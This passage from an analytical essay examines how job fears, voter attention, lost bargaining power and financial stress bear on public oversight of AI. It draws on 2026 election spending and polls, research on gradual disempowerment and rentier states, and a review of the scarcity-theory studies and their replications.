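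Neither side's spending achieved much. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In a Democratic primary in New York, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

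### How much voters cared

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters, largely because pollsters asked different questions. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%, Mills reports. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. These results are compatible, since a voter can care about data centers but care more about grocery prices. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

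AI also ranked well below the top concerns in other surveys. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Before the election, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

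Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In the fall of 2026, 1% named technology and another 1% named unemployment or jobs, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, which has no separate row for AI. Both figures count against the idea that job fears will drive AI policy, the jobs figure at least as much as the technology figure. But the low jobs figure is unsurprising with unemployment near 4%, and some people who worry about AI may have answered "the economy".

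Voters who rank AI low among their concerns may still want stricter rules. Respondents to Cygnal's survey named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug makers, as industries Democrats should crack down on. Because few people vote on the issue, legislators could act on that wish or ignore it with little political risk.

### Fear of losing control of AI

Much of the public's support for AI regulation comes from concerns other than jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

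The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas of life. Expected harm outweighed expected benefit by 63 points for privacy and data security, 50 for children's safety online and 46 for jobs. Jobs therefore rank high among people's worries, but not first. A person can have all these worries at once, so their answer to a general question about regulation doesn't show which one prompted it.

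The events of September point more clearly to fear of losing control. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, warning that AI systems could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for deliberately pacing the development of the most advanced models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a safety bill for such models in 2024, has since told state authorities to draw up new proposals, possibly including a "kill switch". Trump rejected new restrictions, arguing that they would help China.

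Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the same month. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

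The bill's main prohibitions depend on what an AI system can do, whether or not it takes anyone's job. Sanders addressed the economic side separately in June, when he proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Garekar describes it as a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, on the principle that everyone should share in wealth built on humanity's collective knowledge. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centers. These proposals respond to economic insecurity, but they would mostly redistribute AI's profits, which would not necessarily help the public learn more about how companies use AI.

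### Strong support and looser rules in Europe

European governments have not turned public support for oversight into steadily tighter rules. Sacchi and Buzzelli found majority support for an independent AI authority in all 11 countries they surveyed, eight of which are in the European Union or closely tied to it. Yet the EU's AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, simplified the bloc's main AI law, the AI Act, and postponed several obligations for "high-risk" systems. The Act classes software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, so employees may have to wait longer for protections that directly affect their jobs. Sacchi and Buzzelli see the change as part of a wider trend among Western policymakers, who hoped that lighter rules would raise productivity, speed up science and bring military advantages.

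The EU still regulates AI more tightly than the US federal government does. But it adopted the AI Act in 2024, before AI had affected many jobs, and largely because of concerns about product safety and fundamental rights. Job fears also lack strong political backing. Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-left parties are the most willing to describe AI as a threat to work, but these parties hold few seats in most European parliaments.

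### What became law

American opponents of data centers quickly won binding results. Besides the ballot contests, dozens of local jurisdictions have enacted moratoriums on new data centers, according to the technology site HotHardware. But these moratoriums do not make any AI model available for inspection, and the developer may build elsewhere.

Promises at state level will be harder to keep. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the plans of the Democrats who won in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and she will also need the legislature's cooperation. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centers, projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, but as a US senator he will have no vote on Texas taxes.

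Concern about jobs can also lead officials to reject restrictions. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium on new data centers, citing jobs, according to The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition*.

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, by McGuire's count, ranging from simple disclosure requirements to compulsory safety tests. That shows that many politicians see an advantage in supporting AI rules, but introducing a bill doesn't commit anyone to passing it. New York's RAISE Act did become law, but it deals with safety rather than jobs.

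Federal proposals from both parties have stalled. Republicans tried to calm anger over electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households and small businesses. The bill failed, and its sponsor, Husted, then lost his seat. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not become law either. In March, the White House published a framework that focused on overriding state AI laws while supporting targeted federal measures to protect children, which suggests that child safety is an easier basis for agreement than jobs.

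### What unions have won

Job fears have had their most direct effect in the workplace. The AFL-CIO's demand that employers guarantee not to use AI for layoffs or pay cuts is the kind of response the mobilization model predicts. Unions can write such demands into enforceable contracts without waiting for Congress.

The victories so far mostly protect things other than jobs. The Communications Workers of America, a union for telecommunications and media workers, has won safeguards that include transparency about automated surveillance at work, Garekar reports. The Politico arbitration was about errors and editorial review. A rule about quality can still save jobs, since a newsroom that must have an editor check every report has to keep some editors. But such a rule does not stop an employer from using AI to do the same work with fewer people.

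Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Garekar that unions' efforts were necessary but insufficient without government retraining programs, which the Trump administration has cut. Unions also reach too few people to create the broad backlash that McGuire expects. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most of the 27% who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete have no union to bargain for them.

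## The argument that lost bargaining power matters more than citizens' state of mind

According to this argument, employers and governments listen to people largely because they need people's work. If AI ends that need, public attention and anger will count for less, and citizens could lose control of AI even if they follow it closely, fill public hearings and vote in large numbers.

For example, suppose a company takes in $1 million a day, and its staff threaten to strike unless it accepts limits on AI that would cost it $20 million. If a strike would stop 80% of the company's business, 30 days of it would cost $24 million, more than accepting the limits. If AI could keep most of the work going, so that a strike would stop only 10% of business, the same 30 days would cost $3 million, and the company would lose less by waiting. The workers may be as well organized and angry as before, but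 they have much less bargaining power.

### From displacement to weaker democracy

Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, argue that AI could weaken democracy by making incomes more unequal. Bell is a researcher at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. In their account, inequality rises if human labor loses value and the gains from AI go to a small group.

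Inequality then damages democracy through elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent, according to the summary Brookings published. Each could plausibly affect oversight of AI. Wealthy owners can spend more on lobbying and campaigns, and offer officials money or future jobs. Populist leaders may attack the courts and agencies that restrain companies, and discontented citizens may not defend them.

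A weakened democracy is less able to tax the rich and support the poor, so inequality rises again. Bell and Korinek expect this loop to speed up after a shock such as AI displacing many workers. The result could be a new equilibrium in which income gaps are much wider and ordinary citizens have less say. The loop could also run the other way, since a stronger democracy would reduce inequality, so their remedies include stronger unions and public financing of election campaigns.

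Populism and discontent affect oversight through people's state of mind, as cognitive overload does in Lahlou's loop. Elite influence does not depend on people's state of mind, because lobbyists can outspend the public just as easily when it is calm and well informed as when it is exhausted. Elite influence may also grow before many people lose their jobs. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. But political spending does not always succeed, as the AI industry found in the 2026 midterms.

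Inequality may not weaken redistribution, because voters who lose out could elect a government that redistributes more. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, accepts that AI may cause social tension and instability in advanced democracies, but thinks economic growth and capable governments may soften the effects.

### Why governments need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical argument. It holds that economies and governments serve human interests reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labor and thought. The paper argues that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because no society has ever been without it.

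Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped make states more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order or side with a crowd.

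AI could reduce each kind of dependence. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government could tax their profits and would have less reason to invest in its people's skills. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace some of the people who might disobey. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complex for citizens to understand without help. This could all happen without a plot against the public, because governments would adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states.

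The milder version of the scenario might look like success, because crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, even as citizens have less and less effect on what the government does. People could lose influence without becoming poor or feeling insecure. Redistribution might not restore that influence, because it could make people dependent on the state that pays them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, doubts that all of humanity would lose power this way. It argues that some people would still own the capital, and that governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. Political leaders with honest AI advisers would also see a threat to their own position coming and have a strong incentive to prevent it. The response accepts that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. That would be nearly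 as bad for public oversight, since the public would lose its say either way.

Its most useful objection is that a gradual process gives people time to notice the problem and respond, perhaps with AI systems that represent their political interests. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But people who discover late that they have lost bargaining power may have little left with which to demand it back.

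### Redistribution or repression

People whose labor nobody needs could still revolt. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a country in which capital owners control the government. A worker can stay at work for a wage *w* or join a revolt at a cost *c*. The revolt succeeds only if enough others join, in which case the worker gains a benefit *b*, which rises with the income of capital owners. A worker who puts the chance of success at *p* joins if

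*pb* − *c* > *w*, or *p* > (*w* + *c*)/*b*.

Suppose the worker's wage is 50, the cost of joining a revolt is 10 and the benefit if it succeeds is 100. The worker joins only if the chance of success is above 60%. If automation cuts the wage to 30 and raises the benefit to 160, a chance above 25% is enough. Automation therefore makes revolt more likely, but each company ignores this when it decides how much to automate.

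The government can respond by limiting automation, sharing income through taxes and public services, or repressing the workers. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of national output, since a government needs trained security forces however many jobs disappear. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation advances. Roughly, if repression costs 10% of output and redistributing 4% would keep the peace, the government redistributes. Once it would have to redistribute more than 10%, it turns to repression. As capital accumulates, the government tends to end up choosing repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In an extension of the model that starts with a democracy, capital owners eventually support a coup.

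This result suggests that public anger may not produce better rules. A weak threat of revolt leads to small concessions, while a strong one makes repression more attractive. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the government represents only capital owners. Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss a model by Roy and Saha in which workers vote on automation and redistribution, and society ends up with either redistribution and as much automation as possible, or moderate automation and no redistribution.

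The Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, whereas US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. The American cases fit the bargaining argument well because the country urgently needed coal and could not get it without miners.

### States that live on oil

Every government so far has needed its people's work, so writers look for evidence in countries that need less of their people's taxes. A rentier state gets much of its income from resources such as oil. Its government can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to ask how it spends the money. It can also use its revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. The essay series *Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will create similar incentives once capital and control over AI matter far more than human labor.

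Political scientists have tested the link between oil and democracy for decades. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. His 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reported robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This supports the comparison with AI less than it may seem to, because the danger AI is supposed to pose in the United States or Europe is turning a democracy into a dictatorship, not helping an existing dictatorship survive.

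Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute any link between resource dependence and authoritarianism. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot show what oil did, because the two countries differ in so many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo tracked changes within each country over time. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

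Defenders of the link between oil and autocracy reply that foreign companies controlled most oil revenue until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s, so a long historical series includes many years in which the money did not reach the state. When researchers estimate missing figures instead of dropping the countries concerned, the link appears, but only after the nationalizations. If that is right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and the same could be true of AI.

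Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers believe they face. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to say that most Omanis live in abject poverty. Rulers who do not need their people may still look after them, though Omanis have gained little power over their government.

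Norway is the best-known exception. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe how it achieved high growth and low inequality despite its oil. It also remained a democracy. The usual explanation is that Norway already had strong institutions when it discovered oil. If so, established democracies should cope better with AI than young or fragile ones. But strong institutions may not last. The Economist (2026) warns Norwegians against complacency about living on their oil fund, partly because politicians are more accountable when they have to ask voters for taxes.

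Norway never stopped needing its people, though. Most adults work and pay high taxes despite the oil. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can survive a large income from resources, but much weaker evidence that one could survive no longer needing workers.

The comparison with oil has other limits. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies need customers at home with money to spend. Oil revenue often goes straight to the government, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, which may use them to resist taxation. An AI company also has to keep investing to stay ahead of its competitors, unlike the owner of an oil field. In these respects, AI may give governments less independence from their citizens than oil does. But AI might also do the work of police officers and soldiers, which oil cannot.

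### Votes without wages

People who lose their jobs can still vote. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites estimates that the president's party loses about one percentage point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could lose Republicans a large enough share of the vote to have reversed Trump's 2024 victory. Job losses also influence voters who are still employed, since people judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbors and to people like themselves.

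These estimates come from a period when employers needed most adults to work, so they may not apply to a society where employers don't. The essay's own historical examples raise the same problem. It argues that the powerful rarely grant social contracts unprompted and that affected groups have to extract them. American workers pressed for the New Deal partly through sit-down strikes, and Britain's postwar welfare state followed wartime mobilization and mass labor organization. In both countries, people had the vote, but they also supplied labor that the government and employers badly needed.

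Another essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, concedes that democracies might survive without needing their voters, but calls this a fragile arrangement that would continue mostly out of inertia.

Retired people's political influence is harder to explain with the bargaining argument. They do no paid work and cannot strike, yet politicians are reluctant to change their pensions. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their payroll taxes into personal accounts instead of Social Security, the US public pension system. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan. *Too old to vote?*, an article on whether votes should carry less weight as people age, discusses the complaint that older citizens have too much influence on elections, which would have no basis if political power came only from work.

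Retirement may even help people politically. Working people divide their political effort between the interests of their industry and those of their age group, while retirees can concentrate on pensions and health care. Retirees also tend to have more time, and in the United States they vote at much higher rates than young people.

But retirees have allies who work. Younger voters expect to draw pensions themselves and would rather not support their parents alone. Many people also think that retirees earned their benefits over a lifetime of work, a claim that a generation kept out of the labor market by AI could not make. The example of retirees shows that people without jobs need not be powerless, but not whether they would be as secure in a society where hardly anyone worked.

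Strikes are also only one source of power. People can sue, boycott a product or block a development. Opponents of data centers won nearly all of November's local ballot contests without striking. Such victories depend on officials who obey the results, and Kulveit and colleagues would say that officials obey partly because governing against the public is difficult, which is still true today.

### Whose preferences US policy follows

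The bargaining argument depends on ordinary people having considerable influence to lose. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page questioned whether Americans do. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, mostly from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, people near the top tenth of earners, and major interest groups.

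When Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organized interests, they found that people on middle incomes had almost no influence on policy, though their views seemed to matter when considered alone. The affluent and organized interests kept a substantial effect. The government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that only one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

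Critics think the study makes the United States look more like an oligarchy than it is. Omar Bashir pointed out that its statistical model explains little of the variation in what becomes policy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that when people get what they want only because the rich want it too, they have no real influence of their own.

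Gilens and Page's data come from decades when the American economy depended on its workers. If they are right, that dependence gave ordinary people little say over national policy, and losing it might change less than the bargaining argument implies. If their critics are right, the middle class has more influence to lose. The study is less informative about AI than about taxes, where rich and middle-income people's interests clearly conflict. Many wealthy Americans may want independent AI safety standards as much as everyone else does, in which case the main obstacle would be the AI industry.

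### Where the predictions differ

If insecurity weakens scrutiny by exhausting people, scrutiny should recover once they feel secure. If job fears create demand for rules, more fear should bring stricter rules, at least where somebody organizes that demand. If lost bargaining power matters more, turnout, complaints and protests could all increase and still have less effect on what companies and governments do, and even secure and prosperous citizens would lose influence.

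Union contracts offer one way to test this argument. Suppose nurses and customer service workers are equally worried about AI and equally well organized, but AI can replace far more of the customer service workers. The argument predicts that only the nurses will keep winning limits on AI. The NewsGuild's victory at Politico counts slightly against the argument, since AI can already draft news reports. However, the journalists were enforcing an existing contract, so the terms they can get in the next one will be better evidence.

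If the argument is right, governments should also become less responsive to wage earners where AI profits sharply raise the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes while taxes on wages shrink, even if turnout stays high. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States.

The arguments also differ on timing. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash only after unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it. If the bargaining-power argument is right, workers who wait for mass job losses before demanding rules will have less leverage. But a two-point rise would take US unemployment only to about 6%, and employers would still need nearly all their current workers.

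## Does financial stress narrow attention?

The idea that financially insecure people have less attention to spare for AI draws on scarcity theory, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out in a 2013 book. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need", whether the shortage is of money, time or calories.

The theory makes two main claims about attention. The first is that money worries impose a "bandwidth tax", meaning they use up mental capacity needed for other tasks. A mother who keeps wondering how to pay the rent would then do worse at anything that takes concentration, such as writing a report at work or filling in a school form. The second is that scarcity causes "tunneling", meaning people concentrate on the scarce resource and manage it better, but neglect other useful information. The same mother might know the price of everything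 in her shopping basket but overlook the interest rate on a loan.

Either claim could be true without the other, so they need separate evidence. The two problems would also affect public oversight differently. A bandwidth tax would make a complicated proposal on AI harder to understand, even for someone who wanted to understand it. Tunneling might stop people from noticing the proposal at all.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

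The best-known evidence for a bandwidth tax comes from *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013). In the first experiment, 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall considered four financial problems, such as how they would pay for a car repair. They were randomly assigned to see a repair cost of either $150 or $1,500. With the problem still on their minds, the shoppers took two computer tests. One was Raven's matrices, a common part of IQ tests, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other measured cognitive control, the ability to override a first impulse.

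Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well after the cheap scenarios. The poorer half did much worse on both tests after the expensive ones, while the richer half's scores hardly changed. The effects ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations across this experiment and its repetitions, which would be about 13 points on an IQ scale. Mani and colleagues compare this to the effect of losing a night's sleep.

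Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The gap disappeared when the scenarios used the same numbers but had nothing to do with money, so large numbers alone had not caused it. The gap remained when shoppers answered each scenario before starting the tests. It also remained when they earned 25 cents for every correct answer, even though the poorer shoppers presumably needed the money more.

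The second study used real changes in income. Sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu are paid once a year, at harvest, and many run short of money before then. Mani and colleagues tested 464 of them before and after the harvest. The share who had recently pawned belongings fell from 78% before the harvest to 4% after it, and the share with loans fell from 99% to 13%. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. After the harvest, they also made fewer mistakes on a test of cognitive control and finished it in about 131 seconds, down from 146.

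The study's design addresses several explanations other than money for why farmers did better after the harvest. Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the same month fell before the harvest for some farmers and after it for others. Festivals and weather are therefore unlikely explanations. Tiredness from harvest work is also unlikely, because the results were similar for 316 farmers who had already cut their cane at the first test but had not yet been paid. To check whether farmers improved because they were taking the tests a second time, the researchers tested 100 others only after the harvest. These farmers did about as well as the repeat test-takers on the puzzles and on speed, though practice may explain part of the drop in mistakes.

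Critics have questioned both the meaning and the size of the effects. *Commentary: "Poverty impedes cognitive function" and "The poor's poor mental power"* (Dang, Xiao and Dewitte, 2015) points out that IQ puzzles have nothing to do with poor people's daily lives. Someone worried about money may see no reason to try hard at them, and might do better than usual at a task that matters to her, such as a financial decision. The paper also notes that distraction does little harm to skills people perform automatically, such as driving, and can even improve them. The 25-cent payments partly address the objection about motivation, but only for the shoppers.

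In the blog post *Replicating scarcity*, Collins considers the effect in the shopping-mall experiments too large to be credible. He argues that if briefly thinking about a car repair lowered people's IQ by 13 points, money worries would have drastic and obvious effects on everyday life. He also distrusts the method, priming, in which researchers prompt people to think about something and measure what they do next, because many other priming results have failed to replicate. He has heard of unpublished failed replications, though that is hearsay. In another piece, *Scarcity*, he reports that Mani and colleagues answered early criticism by pooling three of their experiments, and he thinks this pooling raises doubts about how robust the effect is.

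The farmers' results are harder to dismiss, because nobody had to remind them of their money problems. The effect was about three-quarters as large as the one at the mall, and the farmers had been short of money for much longer than the mall experiment lasted.

### Tests around payday

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) looked for the same effect among 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less. They randomly assigned each person to receive an online survey shortly before or after payday. In one study, the median person in the before-payday group had spent 20% less over the previous week than the median person in the after-payday group. In a second study, the difference was 33%.

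The two groups performed about equally well on every test of thinking, including memory, attention and the ability to resist an obvious but wrong answer. The second study used an online version of the farmers' cognitive control test. People who took it before payday were no slower, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Carvalho and colleagues calculated that the farmers slowed by 1.12 standard deviations, more than 20 times that limit. Performance was also no worse before payday among people under greater strain, such as those who could not easily raise $2,000 in an emergency. Yet the people tested before payday said they thought about money more.

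The study also gives some evidence about tunneling. Participants divided $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. Before payday, people took about $10 more early if they could have it that day. But they responded to changes in the interest rate as much as the after-payday group did, which suggests they had not stopped paying attention to the future. They were also no more inclined to put off work when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later. The simplest explanation is that they needed cash that week.

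The original researchers, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, argue in *Scarcity and cognitive function around payday* that the comparison between people surveyed before and after payday was too blurred to reveal an effect, because nearly half the people in the second study received two payments within the month. For someone paid every two weeks, a survey seven days before one payday is also seven days after the previous one. When the researchers accounted for how close to payday each person finished the survey, the before-payday group's share of correct answers was about 5.5 percentage points lower than the after-payday group's. People tested in the last three days before payday scored 4.8% lower than the after-payday group.

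The objection about two-week pay cycles is reasonable, but the reanalysis also has a weakness. People were randomly assigned to the before-payday or after-payday group, but they chose when to take the test. In the before-payday group, those who waited longest were tested closest to payday and did worst. Those who waited longest in the after-payday group also did worse. This could mean that their money was running low again, but it could equally mean that people who put off surveys take less care over tests. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and adjusting for some of the differences between early and late respondents made the effect smaller but did not remove it. They also note that the findings depend on choices such as whether to analyze test scores or speed.

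Carvalho and colleagues' original comparison is therefore the stronger evidence, at least for the ordinary ups and downs of a pay cycle. It may be less informative about longer or deeper hardship. Its participants knew when their money would come, whereas the farmers were unsure how much they would earn and when the mill would pay.

Uncertainty about income may affect thinking separately from low income itself. Mani and colleagues describe research by Lichand and Mani on Brazilian farmers, which used automated phone surveys so that nobody could choose when to be tested. Low income impaired thinking in the poorest municipalities, but uncertainty about income, caused by the risk of drought, had a larger effect across a wide range of incomes. If the same is true of office workers, fear of losing a job to AI could strain the attention of people who are still on full pay. But most workers who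 worry about AI face a vaguer and more distant threat than a drought that can ruin this year's crop.

### The blueberry game

Much of the evidence for tunneling comes from a 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In the paper's most important experiment, 68 people played "Angry Blueberries", a computer game in which they fired blueberries at targets. Each level had seven targets, and players earned one point for each target they hit and three more for clearing the level. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and "poor" players had 30, or three per level. Players in either group could move on to a new level after a single shot.

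Some players could also borrow extra shots once they had used up their shots for a level, but each extra shot took two from their overall budget.

The poor players aimed for longer. When players could not borrow, the poor earned 2.31 points per shot and the rich earned 1.67. When they could borrow, the poor borrowed the equivalent of 24% of their budget and the rich only 2%. Borrowing hurt the poor players, who earned only 1.77 points per shot when they had the option. Shah and his coauthors concluded that scarcity had made people focus on the shot in front of them and neglect the consequences of borrowing. The experiment appeared to show both the focus and the neglect that make up tunneling. Because it assigned scarcity at random, other differences between poor and rich people were unlikely to explain the results.

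In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (September 2026), tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan showed that the rules of the game could explain both results. Targets disappear when a player hits them, so later shots on a level tend to earn less. The first shot earned 2.81 points on average, the third 1.80, and the fifteenth, which only rich players could take, 0.69.

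Suppose two equally skilled players earn 3 points with their first shot on a level, 2 with each of the next two, and 1 with each of the three after that. One has to stop after three shots and earns 7 points, or 2.33 per shot. The other takes all six shots and earns 10, or 1.67 per shot. The first player looks more accurate despite aiming no better, and the gap is almost the same as in the original experiment.

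A fair comparison uses only the first three shots on each level, which both groups could take. On those shots, tho Pesch and colleagues found that poor players earned 2.63 points and rich players 2.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for poor players, but the original researchers had repeated it in 2019 with 974 players, and those data show no meaningful difference. Poor players did aim for longer, which could mean they were concentrating harder or just hesitating.

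The borrowing result has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only when they had run out of shots with targets still standing. This happened to poor players on 45% of levels and to rich players on 2%.

| | "Poor" players | "Rich" players |
|---|---|---|
| Levels on which they could borrow | 45% | 2% |
| How often they borrowed when they could | 69% | 100% |
| Levels on which they borrowed, out of 100 | about 31 | 2 |

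Poor players borrowed far more often overall because they had far more chances to borrow. Given the chance, they declined about a third of the time, while rich players never did. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and only 40% of the rich players ever faced the choice, so it is not good evidence that scarcity makes people more careful. But it does not fit the idea that poor players had stopped noticing the downside of borrowing.

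Tho Pesch and colleagues then ran a new version of the game with 174 players, in which rich and poor faced the same number of decisions. On each of the first ten levels, players could spend shots on insurance against a drought that might later destroy some of their points. Eight policies were good value and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, poor players should have bought less of the worthwhile insurance. On average, they bought 4.74 of the eight good policies and rich players bought 4.92, which was statistically equivalent. Poor players were also less likely to buy the scams.

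This experiment was smaller than planned, and the researchers departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. Giving paid online volunteers few blueberries is also a poor substitute for studying families with little money, but the original experiment has the same problem. Most of the 2012 paper's results held up when the original team repeated the experiments, and tho Pesch and colleagues got the same results when they ran the original analyses. They object that these results do not show a change in attention, and repeating the experiments does not answer that objection.

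They also point out that the theory is very hard to test. Nobody has said clearly what lies inside the tunnel, so the theory can explain opposite results. If a poor person makes a good decision about a loan, its supporters can say that she was focusing on money, and if she makes a bad one, they can say that the interest rate fell outside her focus.

Other research supports the focusing half of the claim more than the neglect half. In an eye-tracking study by Tomm and Zhao, which tho Pesch and colleagues discuss, people with a small budget spent more of their time looking at the prices on a menu and less looking at information about a discount, but they were no less likely to ask for the discount. Another study found that people were more likely to notice an unexpected event in a video, such as a gorilla appearing, just before payday, when tunneling should have made them less likely to notice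 it.

### Replications and newer studies

The wider research on scarcity has a mixed record. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 studies from papers that cited the blueberry experiment's authors, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Only four of the 20 effects were statistically significant again, and six were in the opposite direction.

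Three of the four successful replications asked people to think about a financial constraint and then make a financial or consumer decision. O'Donnell and colleagues concluded that feeling poor may change how people spend, but that reminders of scarcity have little effect on cognitive ability. They could repeat only studies that worked online, which excluded the study of sugarcane farmers. Shah, Mullainathan and other scarcity researchers disputed the audit in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), and its defenders responded in *Reply to Shah et al. & Lynch et al* (2023).

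A large Hungarian experiment tested whether reminders of money distract poorer people more than richer ones. Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance…*, had 4,280 people read a few phrases and write down what came to mind. Some read phrases about money, such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex", and others read neutral ones, such as "cold water tap". Everyone then took a fast-paced test designed to catch brief lapses of attention. The financial phrases did not affect poorer people more than richer ones, and the study was large enough to make this strong evidence.

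The phrases may have had no effect because they made people think about scarcity without making them worry about their own money. If so, a headline about AI layoffs at someone else's company may be no more distracting than the words "unpaid bills". A rumor of layoffs at one's own employer could be more distracting.

Szecsi and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 13 studies, which found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The studies varied widely, and the typical one had 96 participants. A study that small can reliably detect only very large effects, so when it does find an effect, its estimate is probably too high.

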